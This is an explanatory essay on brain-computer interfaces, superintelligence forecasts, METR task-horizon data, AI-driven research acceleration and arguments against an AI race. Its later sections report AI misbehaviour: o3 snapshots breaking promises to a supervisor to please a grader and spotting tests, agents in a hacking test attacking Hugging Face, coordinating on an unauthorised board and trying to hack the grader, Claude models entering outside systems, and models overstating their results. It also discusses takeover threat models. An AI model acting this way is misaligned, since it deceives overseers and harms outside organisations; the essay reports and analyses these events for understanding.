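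Reading brain signals also carries risks, because a decoder can pick up thoughts the user didn't mean to share. In 2025 a Stanford team decoded sentences that four participants only imagined saying, with up to 74% of words correct. When the participants counted shapes silently, the decoder picked up some of the numbers, although nobody had asked them to say anything to themselves. The team then added a mental password, "chitty chitty bang bang", which unlocks the decoder, and the system recognised it more than 98% of the time. The password protects users from accidental decoding, but not from someone who takes control of the password away from them.

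### Implants and lasting totalitarianism

Brain-computer interfaces are most worrying in the hands of governments. In 2021 Jack Rafferty argued in the *Journal of Futures Studies* that they raise the risk of a totalitarian regime that never ends. He built on work by the economist Bryan Caplan, who asked in 2008 why totalitarian regimes fall. Stalin and Mao died in power with most of their opponents dead or silent, but their successors had privately come to dislike the system and relaxed it. A regime could last much longer if it could find out what its officials really thought.

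Rafferty argued that implants could do that, and could also reward loyal thoughts and punish disloyal ones. In 2002, researchers in New York steered rats through obstacle courses by remote control, stimulating the brain area that senses the whiskers to signal a turn and the reward centre when the rat obeyed. A government that did something similar to its own elite would have no reformers to fear and would pass its ideology on from one generation to the next. Such a future counts as an existential catastrophe even though humanity survives.

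The technology is a long way from letting a government monitor its population's thoughts. Decoders need hours of training with a willing user. In 2023, researchers at the University of Texas reconstructed the gist of stories from brain scans, but found that people could defeat the decoder by silently naming animals or telling themselves a different story. Implanting devices in a whole population would be expensive and would meet more resistance than the cameras and phones that police already use. A dictator may get most of what he wants by using AI to read everyone's messages instead.

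But bci/acc aims to remove these very obstacles. McConaghy hopes for cheap devices, public enthusiasm and a two-way link that hundreds of millions of people wear all day and choose to train on their own reactions. If he succeeded, a later government would only need to control the software, without having to operate on anybody. People might still accept that danger if implants were likely to save them from AI, which could be the greater risk. But the evidence so far makes it hard to believe that implants would save them.

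### Laws on neural data

Chile was the first country to respond, amending its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American company that sells EEG headsets, to delete the brain data of Guido Girardi, a former senator who had bought a headset and had helped write the amendment.

In the United States, Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. Colorado protects this data only if a company uses it, or intends to use it, to identify someone, so a company that uses it only to tell whether a customer is bored may fall outside the law. California leaves out anything a company infers from other sources, such as eye movements, which can reveal much the same thing.

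The European Union's AI Act, whose first bans took effect in February 2025, forbids AI that uses subliminal or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. Its preamble mentions machine-brain interfaces as a possible means of doing this. China issued ethical guidelines in 2024 that permit research on enhancing healthy people only under strict conditions.

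In November 2025 the member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted the first global standard on the ethics of neurotechnology. It advises against giving children neurotechnology devices except as treatment, and warns employers against using them to monitor staff productivity. Countries aren't obliged to follow it. The American state laws are binding, but they restrict companies and largely exempt the state governments that passed them, so they offer little protection against the kind of regime Rafferty described.

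## Is superintelligence imminent? Forecasts and evidence (2023 to 2026)

McConaghy told Rutt that superintelligence was three to ten years away, and much of the urgency on both sides of this dispute comes from forecasts like his. Most of the forecast dates are still in the future, but enough has happened since 2023 to check how accurate the forecasts have been so far.

### Forecasts from 2023 to 2025

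*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the 2022 survey, the 50% date was 2060. The release of ChatGPT between the two surveys probably explains much of the change.

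The answers depended heavily on wording. When the organisers asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the 50% date was 2116, 69 years later. The two dates should be close together, because a machine that does every task better than people can also do every job. Most AI researchers seem to have had no settled view. Their nearer forecasts are easier to check. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* mentions their forecast that AI might be able to download an open model and fine-tune it without help as soon as 2028. By 2026, AI agents were already doing harder engineering than that.

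McConaghy made his forecast in February 2024, so his window runs from early 2027 to early 2034 and hasn't begun. He recalled on The Jim Rutt Show that people in the field used to talk over beers about superintelligence being 20 years away, and said those 20 years had now passed. Superintelligence hasn't arrived, so that earlier forecast was wrong.

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently left OpenAI, published an essay called *Situational Awareness*. He estimated that the computing power used to train leading models was growing about threefold a year, and that better algorithms added about as much again. Combined, these increased what he called effective compute tenfold a year, or ten-thousandfold in four years. He compared GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschool child and GPT-4, from 2023, to a clever high-school student, and expected another jump of that size by 2027. He found it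 "strikingly plausible" that AI could do an AI researcher's job by then. The comparison is loose, because GPT-4 had broader knowledge than any student but couldn't have completed a week's homework by itself.

The best-known forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), came out in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with four others. It tells a story in which AI takes over programming, then AI research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. It has one ending in which the companies race and another in which they slow down. Many readers took the title as a firm prediction, so Kokotajlo and his co-writers later added a note that 2027 was only the single most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later. For example, if 2027 has a 20% chance and no later year has more than 10%, 2027 is the most likely year, but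 the date is still more likely to fall after it. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the co-writers, says the story's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing.

Kokotajlo and his co-writers have since moved their dates in both directions. At the start of 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that they put autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. A few months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it. In August the group judged that events were moving at 70 to 90% of the speed in their story. The largest change came in November,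 in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). All of them now think an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers will probably arrive during 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down.

Within eleven months, the same group went from forecasting superintelligence in 2034 to forecasting automated AI research in 2027. These are different milestones, and revising a forecast is better than defending it. But if a method's forecasts change this much in a year, they could easily change again.

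### The length of tasks that AI can finish

Many of these forecasts relied on measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR pays skilled people to do well over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then has an AI agent, which is a model with tools that can take many steps without help, attempt each task six times. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, at which METR expects the agent to succeed half the time.

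METR finds it by fitting a curve. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*b*</sup>),

where *h* is the time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 12 hours and *b* is 1, the agent succeeds on 50% of 12-hour tasks, 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks.

Horizons have grown very fast. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) lists about 30 seconds for the best model of 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. METR's original estimate was a doubling every seven months. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the newer data, the recent rate is closer to tenfold a year, which means doubling about every 3.6 months. The difference matters a great deal when we extend the trend from Opus 4.6:

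| Length of task | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| A month of work (170 hours) | Spring 2028 | Spring 2027 |
| A year of work (2,000 hours) | Mid-2030 | Spring 2028 |

According to the same post, the faster rate will probably be temporary. Companies had been spending heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. They could increase that spending very quickly while it was a small share of their total budget, but once it is a large share, it can grow only about as fast as the budget itself.

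METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that a 12-hour horizon does not mean AI can do 12 hours of anyone's job, though people often read it that way. The human times come from people who are new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day, and someone who knew the code would often be much faster. The tasks also have clear instructions and answers that a computer can mark, and agents do worse on messy work or when a person judges the whole result. Success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and among tasks near that length, it succeeded every time on a third and failed every time on another third.

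By 2026 METR was also running out of hard tasks. When it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities needed for AI research were also becoming harder to measure. A test that the best models nearly always pass can't show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

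### Computing power and famous proofs

Computing power is easier to measure, and the amount used in the largest training runs has grown by a factor of four or five a year since around 2010. Some of that growth came from better chips, but more came from higher spending. If a company's biggest training run costs $1 billion and the cost triples every year, it will cost $243 billion after five years, and few companies could pay for another tripling. So this trend can support a forecast for a few years but not for a few decades, unless AI brings in enough revenue to fund its own growth.

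The amount of computing is also not enough to predict what a model will be able to do with it, and McConaghy's comparison between chips and brains had the same problem. Aschenbrenner had to guess what another ten-thousandfold increase would make possible, and someone who accepted all his numbers could still have guessed differently.

Mathematics gave a much more vivid sign of progress in 2026. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate answers to many problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson quotes a specialist who had worked on the conjecture for years and said the proof introduces a completely new construction. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician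 just solved math's most famous problem*, in Understanding AI, describes how he found it with Claude.

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. Counterexamples, which a computer might find by brute-force search, made up a smaller share of the AI results than of recent human ones. It is no longer reasonable to argue that AI can only rearrange what people already know.

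But mathematics suits AI unusually well. A program such as Lean can check every step of a proof, so an AI can try thousands of approaches and easily discard the failures, and developers can train it on the ones that worked. A company that wants to know whether a new training method will still help at a hundred times the scale has no such program, so it has to spend the money and wait for the result. The Riemann proof also began with a mathematician choosing the approach, though he said Claude had far outpaced him by the end.

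### AI that does AI research

If AI could do all the work of AI researchers, it could start the loop that Good called an intelligence explosion. AI has done badly in the public tests of this ability. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, for which it asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. Epoch paid for thousands of dollars of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups also overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the human method and still didn't fully solve the task.

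In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on something closer to ordinary science in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave the agents the central questions of two good unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing for each, and had the papers' own authors grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both pieces of research. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post about the study, calls earlier tests helpful but limited because they covered only narrow tasks where success is easy to verify.

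Three research problems are a small sample, and a hard one because people had already solved them well. A human researcher given six days on somebody else's question might fail too, and nobody counts the ideas that human researchers tried and dropped before they found the method Epoch AI chose. Still, a system about to replace all human researchers should have done better.

The evidence from inside the companies looks very different. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, ending in late October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. Their main finding, reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of this was due to AI.

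The published figure comes from an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that about 80% of the present speed-up was due to AI. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers, and adds that much of the removed evidence could be read in more than one way.

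Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a doubling of the pace of progress matters more than it sounds. She divides progress into the two sources Aschenbrenner used, computing power and better methods. If each used to contribute half, and total progress doubles while computing power grows no faster than before, better methods must supply all of the extra progress, so they are now improving three times as fast. If methods used to contribute two-thirds, they are improving two and a half times as fast.

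She then asks how much more work researchers must be getting done. They need both labour and computing power to test their ideas, and in a simple economic model where the two matter equally,

rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × computing for experiments).

Tripling the rate of discovery with the same computing requires nine times as much labour. Cotra considers a range of two to three times the rate of discovery, which requires four to nine times the labour. She raises her guess to about ten times because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times. If that speed-up kept growing as AI improved, a naive extrapolation would reach superintelligence within a year.

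This calculation assumes the doubling, so it can't be evidence for it. If computing matters more than labour, the required speed-up of labour is even larger, and at some point it becomes more plausible that something else caused part of the acceleration. The staff's own figure adds little support, because people are poor judges of their own speed. In a 2025 experiment, METR found that experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools are far better now, but people haven't necessarily become better at judging their own speed.

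Lifland and colleagues used the METR figures to estimate that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, their own model had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's assumptions. They then used several methods to predict when AI would outperform the best human AI researchers. Extending the recent pace in a straight line gave July or September 2027, depending on whether they allowed for uncertainty in their inputs. Extending the staff's reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. Keeping only the model runs that matched the 1.7 speed-up gave February 2027, and also requiring a speed-up of only 1.2 in May gave a later date.

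These dates agree, but most of the methods behind them use METR's estimate or Anthropic's internal data, so an error in either would affect several of them together. If we attribute 80% of the extra progress to AI, as METR did, a speed-up of 1.9 gives an AI contribution of about 1.7. The speed-up of 1.4 that METR got from all developers' models gives about 1.3, the top of the range that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The lower figure isn't necessarily more accurate, since Anthropic may be ahead of other developers. But the difference shows how much of the new urgency depends on one company's benchmark scores.

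The failed research tests could be compatible with the fast progress inside Anthropic. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, while the tests that AI failed called for judgement about what was worth trying. Anthropic also has newer models than the public and runs them on far more computing power. If engineering takes up 80% of the time on a research project and AI makes it instantaneous, the project goes five times as fast, but no faster until AI can do the remaining 20%. The main uncertainty is whether that remainder will hold up progress for years. In June 2026 Epoch AI split AI research into more than sixty tasks and scored from 0 to 5 how far AI automates each one. Repeating the exercise every few months would show whether the low scores are rising too.

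According to Cotra, Anthropic wrote in its stock market listing documents that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration by AI, and she thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

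### Christiano's warning and the missing quadrant

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, gave three days of talks in Toronto in November 2026. Forbes Australia, in *'Sock puppets'*, quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worries that training rewards models for high scores, so they learn to game whoever is grading them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast Christiano described a possible takeover within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

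The same month, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They think too many people either expect superintelligence to remake society or want to leave things as they are, and they take neither position. They call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on work that is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended work, and they argue that AI's effects will depend mostly on how fast people and organisations change. They want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient, which they consider the most neglected defence against AI's dangers.

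Organisations change slowly, which is a good reason to doubt that AI will transform hospitals or courts by 2028. Hospitals have to retrain staff, settle who is liable and replace old computers, and better AI removes few of those obstacles quickly. Slow adoption is a weaker answer to Christiano, because a takeover wouldn't depend on hospitals adopting AI. If three or four companies automate AI research, their systems could improve a great deal while most of the economy looks the same. A takeover would need some access to the outside world, but companies and governments are already giving AI agents access to their accounts and computer systems.

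Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan could give a better reply by pointing to the chasm itself. If AI research needs the open-ended judgement that models lacked in the Epoch AI and Kirgis tests, the loop may stall before it reaches superintelligence. Some evidence supports this, but not much, and it will quickly go out of date if newer models start to pass such tests. Anyone who relies on it should say what result would change their mind.

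Mowshowitz, who has long argued for caution, thinks some of his allies have gone too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Short timelines therefore deserve considerable weight, probably more than most AI researchers gave them in 2023, but nobody has grounds to treat any particular year as settled.

### What the date means for each argument

Suppose superintelligence built today would carry a 20% risk of extinction and safety research halves that risk every five years. If it arrives in 2028, the risk will have fallen to about 15%, and waiting one more year would remove another two percentage points. If it arrives in 2047, the middle forecast from the 2023 survey, the risk will be about 1%, and waiting one more year would remove only 0.14 of a point. For people now alive, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it removed at least about 0.76 of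 a point, even if superintelligence would end all death. With these invented numbers, a year's delay is clearly worthwhile in 2028 but probably isn't in 2047, unless AI saves far fewer lives than its supporters hope.

The case for caution is stronger if superintelligence is near, mainly because there is less time for safety research. If it is distant, people who want caution don't need to stop AI this year, but they can still use the time to fund research and agree on rules.

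The arrival date of superintelligence matters much less to the e/acc argument. A year's delay means roughly as many deaths in 2047 as in 2028. Someone who thinks the extinction risk is near zero can therefore consistently want to go ahead at either date, but the date is not evidence that the risk is that low.

Accelerationists can't easily argue both that AI will soon cure nearly every disease and that it is much too weak to be dangerous. Specialised tools for designing drugs might save many lives without being able to take over anything, but then a pause on the most general systems wouldn't have to delay the cures.

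The forecast dates are the biggest problem for bci/acc, because it needs interfaces to mature before superintelligence arrives. McConaghy promises at least a hundredfold increase in bandwidth. The bandwidth record for cursor control has been doubling about every five and a half years, and at that pace it would grow a hundredfold by about 2063. If McConaghy's programme succeeded and bandwidth doubled every two years instead, the hundredfold increase would come in about 2040.

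| Superintelligence arrives in | Bandwidth gain at the present pace | Gain if bandwidth doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 1.3 times | 2 times |
| 2034 | 2.7 times | 16 times |
| 2047 | 14 times | 1,400 times |
| 2066 | 150 times | About a million times |

In 2028 and 2034 even the faster programme is well below a hundred. In 2066 the slower one is already enough, so medical companies could develop the devices for patients without a movement to hurry them. Accelerating interfaces makes the difference only if superintelligence arrives between about 2040 and 2063. The survey's date of 2047 is within that period, but McConaghy's own forecast of 2027 to 2034 is too early.

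The table also favors his case because it ignores the time needed to operate on millions of people and assumes that more bandwidth would help, although deliberate thought seems to run at only about ten bits per second. A breakthrough could bring better interfaces sooner than the trend indicates. But AI that could make such a breakthrough in the next few years would probably be close to superintelligence, and people would have to rely on that AI before they had the devices meant to protect them from it.

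Mowshowitz proposes a useful test for any plan about AI. A plan is bad if it needs more time than we may have should the crucial events come in 2027, or if it fails should they come later. Research on interfaces could pass as a hedge in case superintelligence arrives later. As the main defence, it fails the first part of the test unless governments or companies delay superintelligence. A delay until 2040 would run six years past the last date in McConaghy's forecast (2034) and thirteen years past the first (2027).

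## The safety case against racing (2023 to 2026)

McConaghy doubts that anyone can arrange such a delay. Most of the people who have tried since 2023 have no interest in implants. They want developers to stop racing, which means developing a technology faster than safety would advise because a rival might get there first. Their argument has four premises:

1. More capable AI systems may pursue goals that their developers never intended.
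2. Nobody can yet verify that a given system doesn't.
3. Some of the resulting failures would be permanent, so nobody could learn from them and try again.
4. Competition cuts the time that developers spend on safety.

If all four premises are true, racing makes a catastrophe more likely, and the winner would suffer it along with everyone else. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis supports only the possibility that the first premise is true. Much of the experimental evidence came in 2025 and 2026, so the early campaigners argued largely from theory.

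### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter. It asked every laboratory to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and to use the time to agree on safety rules that outside experts could audit. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading company paused. Musk, who signed the letter, registered a new AI company, xAI, the same month.

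In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, signed it. The statement didn't ask anyone to stop anything, which made it easy for them to sign. Some accelerationists dismissed it as advertising, or as a bid for rules that would keep out competitors. The signatures show that people running leading AI companies shared the worry, though not how large the risk is.

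Yudkowsky refused to sign the March letter because he thought it asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, and wrote in *Time* that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares made the full argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Yudkowsky and Soares start from how developers make AI. Training adjusts billions of numbers in a model until its outputs score well, without anyone writing its behaviour line by line. Any motives that form along the way only have to produce good scores during training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with human evolution. Natural selection gave us a taste for sweetness because it led our ancestors to energy-rich food, but we later invented sucralose, which is sweet and provides almost no energy. Similarly, an AI trained to please its users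 might, once it had enough power, turn to something else that satisfies its learned preferences better than users do.

The analogy is limited because evolution had no aim and no way to test its results, whereas developers can test a model and retrain it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that every such test happens on a system too weak to take over, and that the first system strong enough to do so has to be safe on the first try. They compare that system to a space probe, which engineers can't bring back for repairs after launch. Their argument is a good reason to doubt that alignment will work, but it doesn't justify the certainty in their title, because a method that worked on many weaker systems might also work on the next one.

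Someone could also accept that an AI's goals will be wrong but deny that it would attack people. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do* draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that a misaligned AGI is quite unlikely to subjugate or eradicate people, and more likely to cooperate with or avoid them. But the argument depends on how powerful agents come to coexist when each can affect the other, so it is most reassuring about an AI roughly as strong as humanity. It is much less reassuring about one that people cannot threaten and that has a use for their land and electricity.

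Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty that would put AI chips under international monitoring, starting with anyone who owns more than about eight of the best chips of 2024. It would also ban research into more efficient ways of training AI.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, argues that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose, even for the winner. In his paper *Control Inversion*, quoted in Import AI (2025), he argues that as AI becomes more intelligent and autonomous, it will "more and more absorb power" instead of granting it. For example, a president whose AI advisers did a month's staff work every hour could read only a summary, would have to trust whoever wrote it, and would fall behind rival governments by stopping to check. The advisers would end up making the decisions even though nobody had disobeyed an order.

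People already delegate to faster and better-informed agents without losing control. Shareholders, for example, can dismiss managers who know far more than they do. But shareholders rely on courts and police to enforce the dismissal, and it is unclear who would enforce people's decisions against a superintelligence.

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, had already proposed that governments close the "gates" to AGI and superintelligence while companies keep building AI tools. On the essay's website, he accepts that built-in refusals may stop a chatbot from helping someone make a bomb, but he thinks refusals do nothing about lost jobs, concentrated power or the replacement of human culture, because these harms would result from people using the systems as intended.

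In October 2025 his institute published a much shorter demand. The statement, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, asks for a ban on developing superintelligence at least until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports the work. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Steve Bannon and the Duchess of Sussex among the first to sign. By the time of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, more than 50,000 people had signed, including five Nobel laureates. The organisers' own polling found that 64% of people agreed with the statement and 5% favoured the status quo, according to Mowshowitz in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

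One signatory, writing in Asia Times, stressed that the statement called for a global ban, not another temporary pause. However, the conditions for lifting the ban are vague. The statement doesn't specify which scientists would have to agree or how to measure their agreement. It also forbids a result rather than an activity, so a regulator would still have to decide which training runs might lead to superintelligence. Christiano's demand for a pause until alignment and security are much better similarly leaves open who would decide when that condition is met.

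Amodei (2026) took a milder position in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing in September that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable, without halting training. He proposed that each company first give outside evaluators the access an employee has, that companies in democracies then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace, and that governments finally seek an agreement with authoritarian states. His company committed to the first step. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added in November that stopping or pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable".

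Amodei's critics doubt that a company competing in the race can set its pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with much of his diagnosis, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports several complaints from the campaigner Nathan Calvin, including that Anthropic's revised safety policy drops its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it can't show that the risk is acceptable. Amodei defended the revision as necessary flexibility, and listed sacrifices the company had made for safety, such as delaying a model.

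OpenAI is a clearer example of competition weakening safety work. In 2023 it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on aligning superintelligence, but it disbanded the team less than a year later. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

### The racing model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how much safety competitors would give up. In their model, *n* teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

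*c* − *s*,

and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. With probability *s* the AI works, and with probability 1 − *s* it causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, losing is as bad as disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own. Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, and all choose the same *s*. One team then considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning goes up by *ε*/*μ*, and beating a rival instead of losing to it is worth *se*. On the other side, the team would have won anyway in one case out of *n*, and in those cases it has made disaster more likely by *ε*. The gain and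 the loss balance when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so the equilibrium is

*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or full safety if that comes to more than 1.

If teams know only their own capability, weak teams cut safety for a chance of winning, which strong teams don't need to do. If they know everyone's, the only capability difference that matters is the leader's margin over the second team, Δ, and the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader picks a safety level of 0.6. The second team could win by cutting its own safety to 0.3, but that would be worth 0.3 to it, the same as letting the leader win (0.6 × 0.5), so it has no reason to try. If the enmity is 1, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.3 to hold off the second team, and the chance of disaster rises from 40% to 70%.

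The next table gives the chance of disaster when *μ* is 2, averaged over all the capabilities that teams might have.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

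More teams make disaster more likely here because a team with a one-in-five chance of winning worries less about what happens if it wins. One exception supports the accelerationists' preference for many competitors. When capability matters much more than cutting corners (*μ* of 6), enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own strength, the chance of disaster is 0.5% with five teams and 2.1% with two, because the best of five teams is rarely weak enough to need a gamble. If the teams can see one another's strength, five are again more dangerous than two.

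The model complicates the case for making AI companies more open. If the gap between the first company and the second is published, the first learns how much safety it has to give up to stay ahead. But without information, nobody can check whether companies are keeping to an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, merging teams and agreeing on common aims, and they note that secrecy can get in the way of trust.

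The model assumes that only the first AI matters and that safety always slows development. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out another assumption, that a disaster hurts every firm equally. Amodei disputes the idea that safety is only a disadvantage. In what he calls a "race to the top", recruits and customers prefer the careful company, and its rivals copy it. That can work for precautions that outsiders notice, such as keeping an AI system from leaking a customer's files. It is less likely to work for precautions against a small chance of losing control of a future system, because customers can't observe that risk and the loss of control would harm people who never bought the product.

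### Evidence that models pursue unintended goals

Developers now train models heavily with reinforcement learning, with an automatic grader scoring each attempt. A model may learn to do the task or to get a high score from the grader. These look the same as long as the grader rewards the right thing.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from early and late in a training run that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other on documents with the two preferences swapped. Then they gave each copy a coding job that it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

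The late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader wanted the task finished and 9% when it believed the grader wanted honesty, a difference of 78 percentage points. For the early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%, a difference of 16 points. In a separate test, training a smaller model to cheat raised its average shift towards the grader's supposed wishes from 33 to 86 points.

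These models lacked the safety training that products get, and the upward trend appeared only on some tasks. But the result bears directly on the second premise, because a model that pursues high scores will also score well on tests of alignment. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to know whether training has only taught models to do well on the existing tests. Some of the models that Højmark and colleagues studied identified the experiment as a test and gave the answer they inferred the testers wanted.

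Incidents have also occurred outside the laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a hacking test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports METR's finding that about 700 agents took part over six days. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, trying to work out how to get past the test. Amodei writes that they also tried to hack the grader. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed its frontier development while it strengthened its safeguards.

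Anthropic had similar trouble on a smaller scale. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

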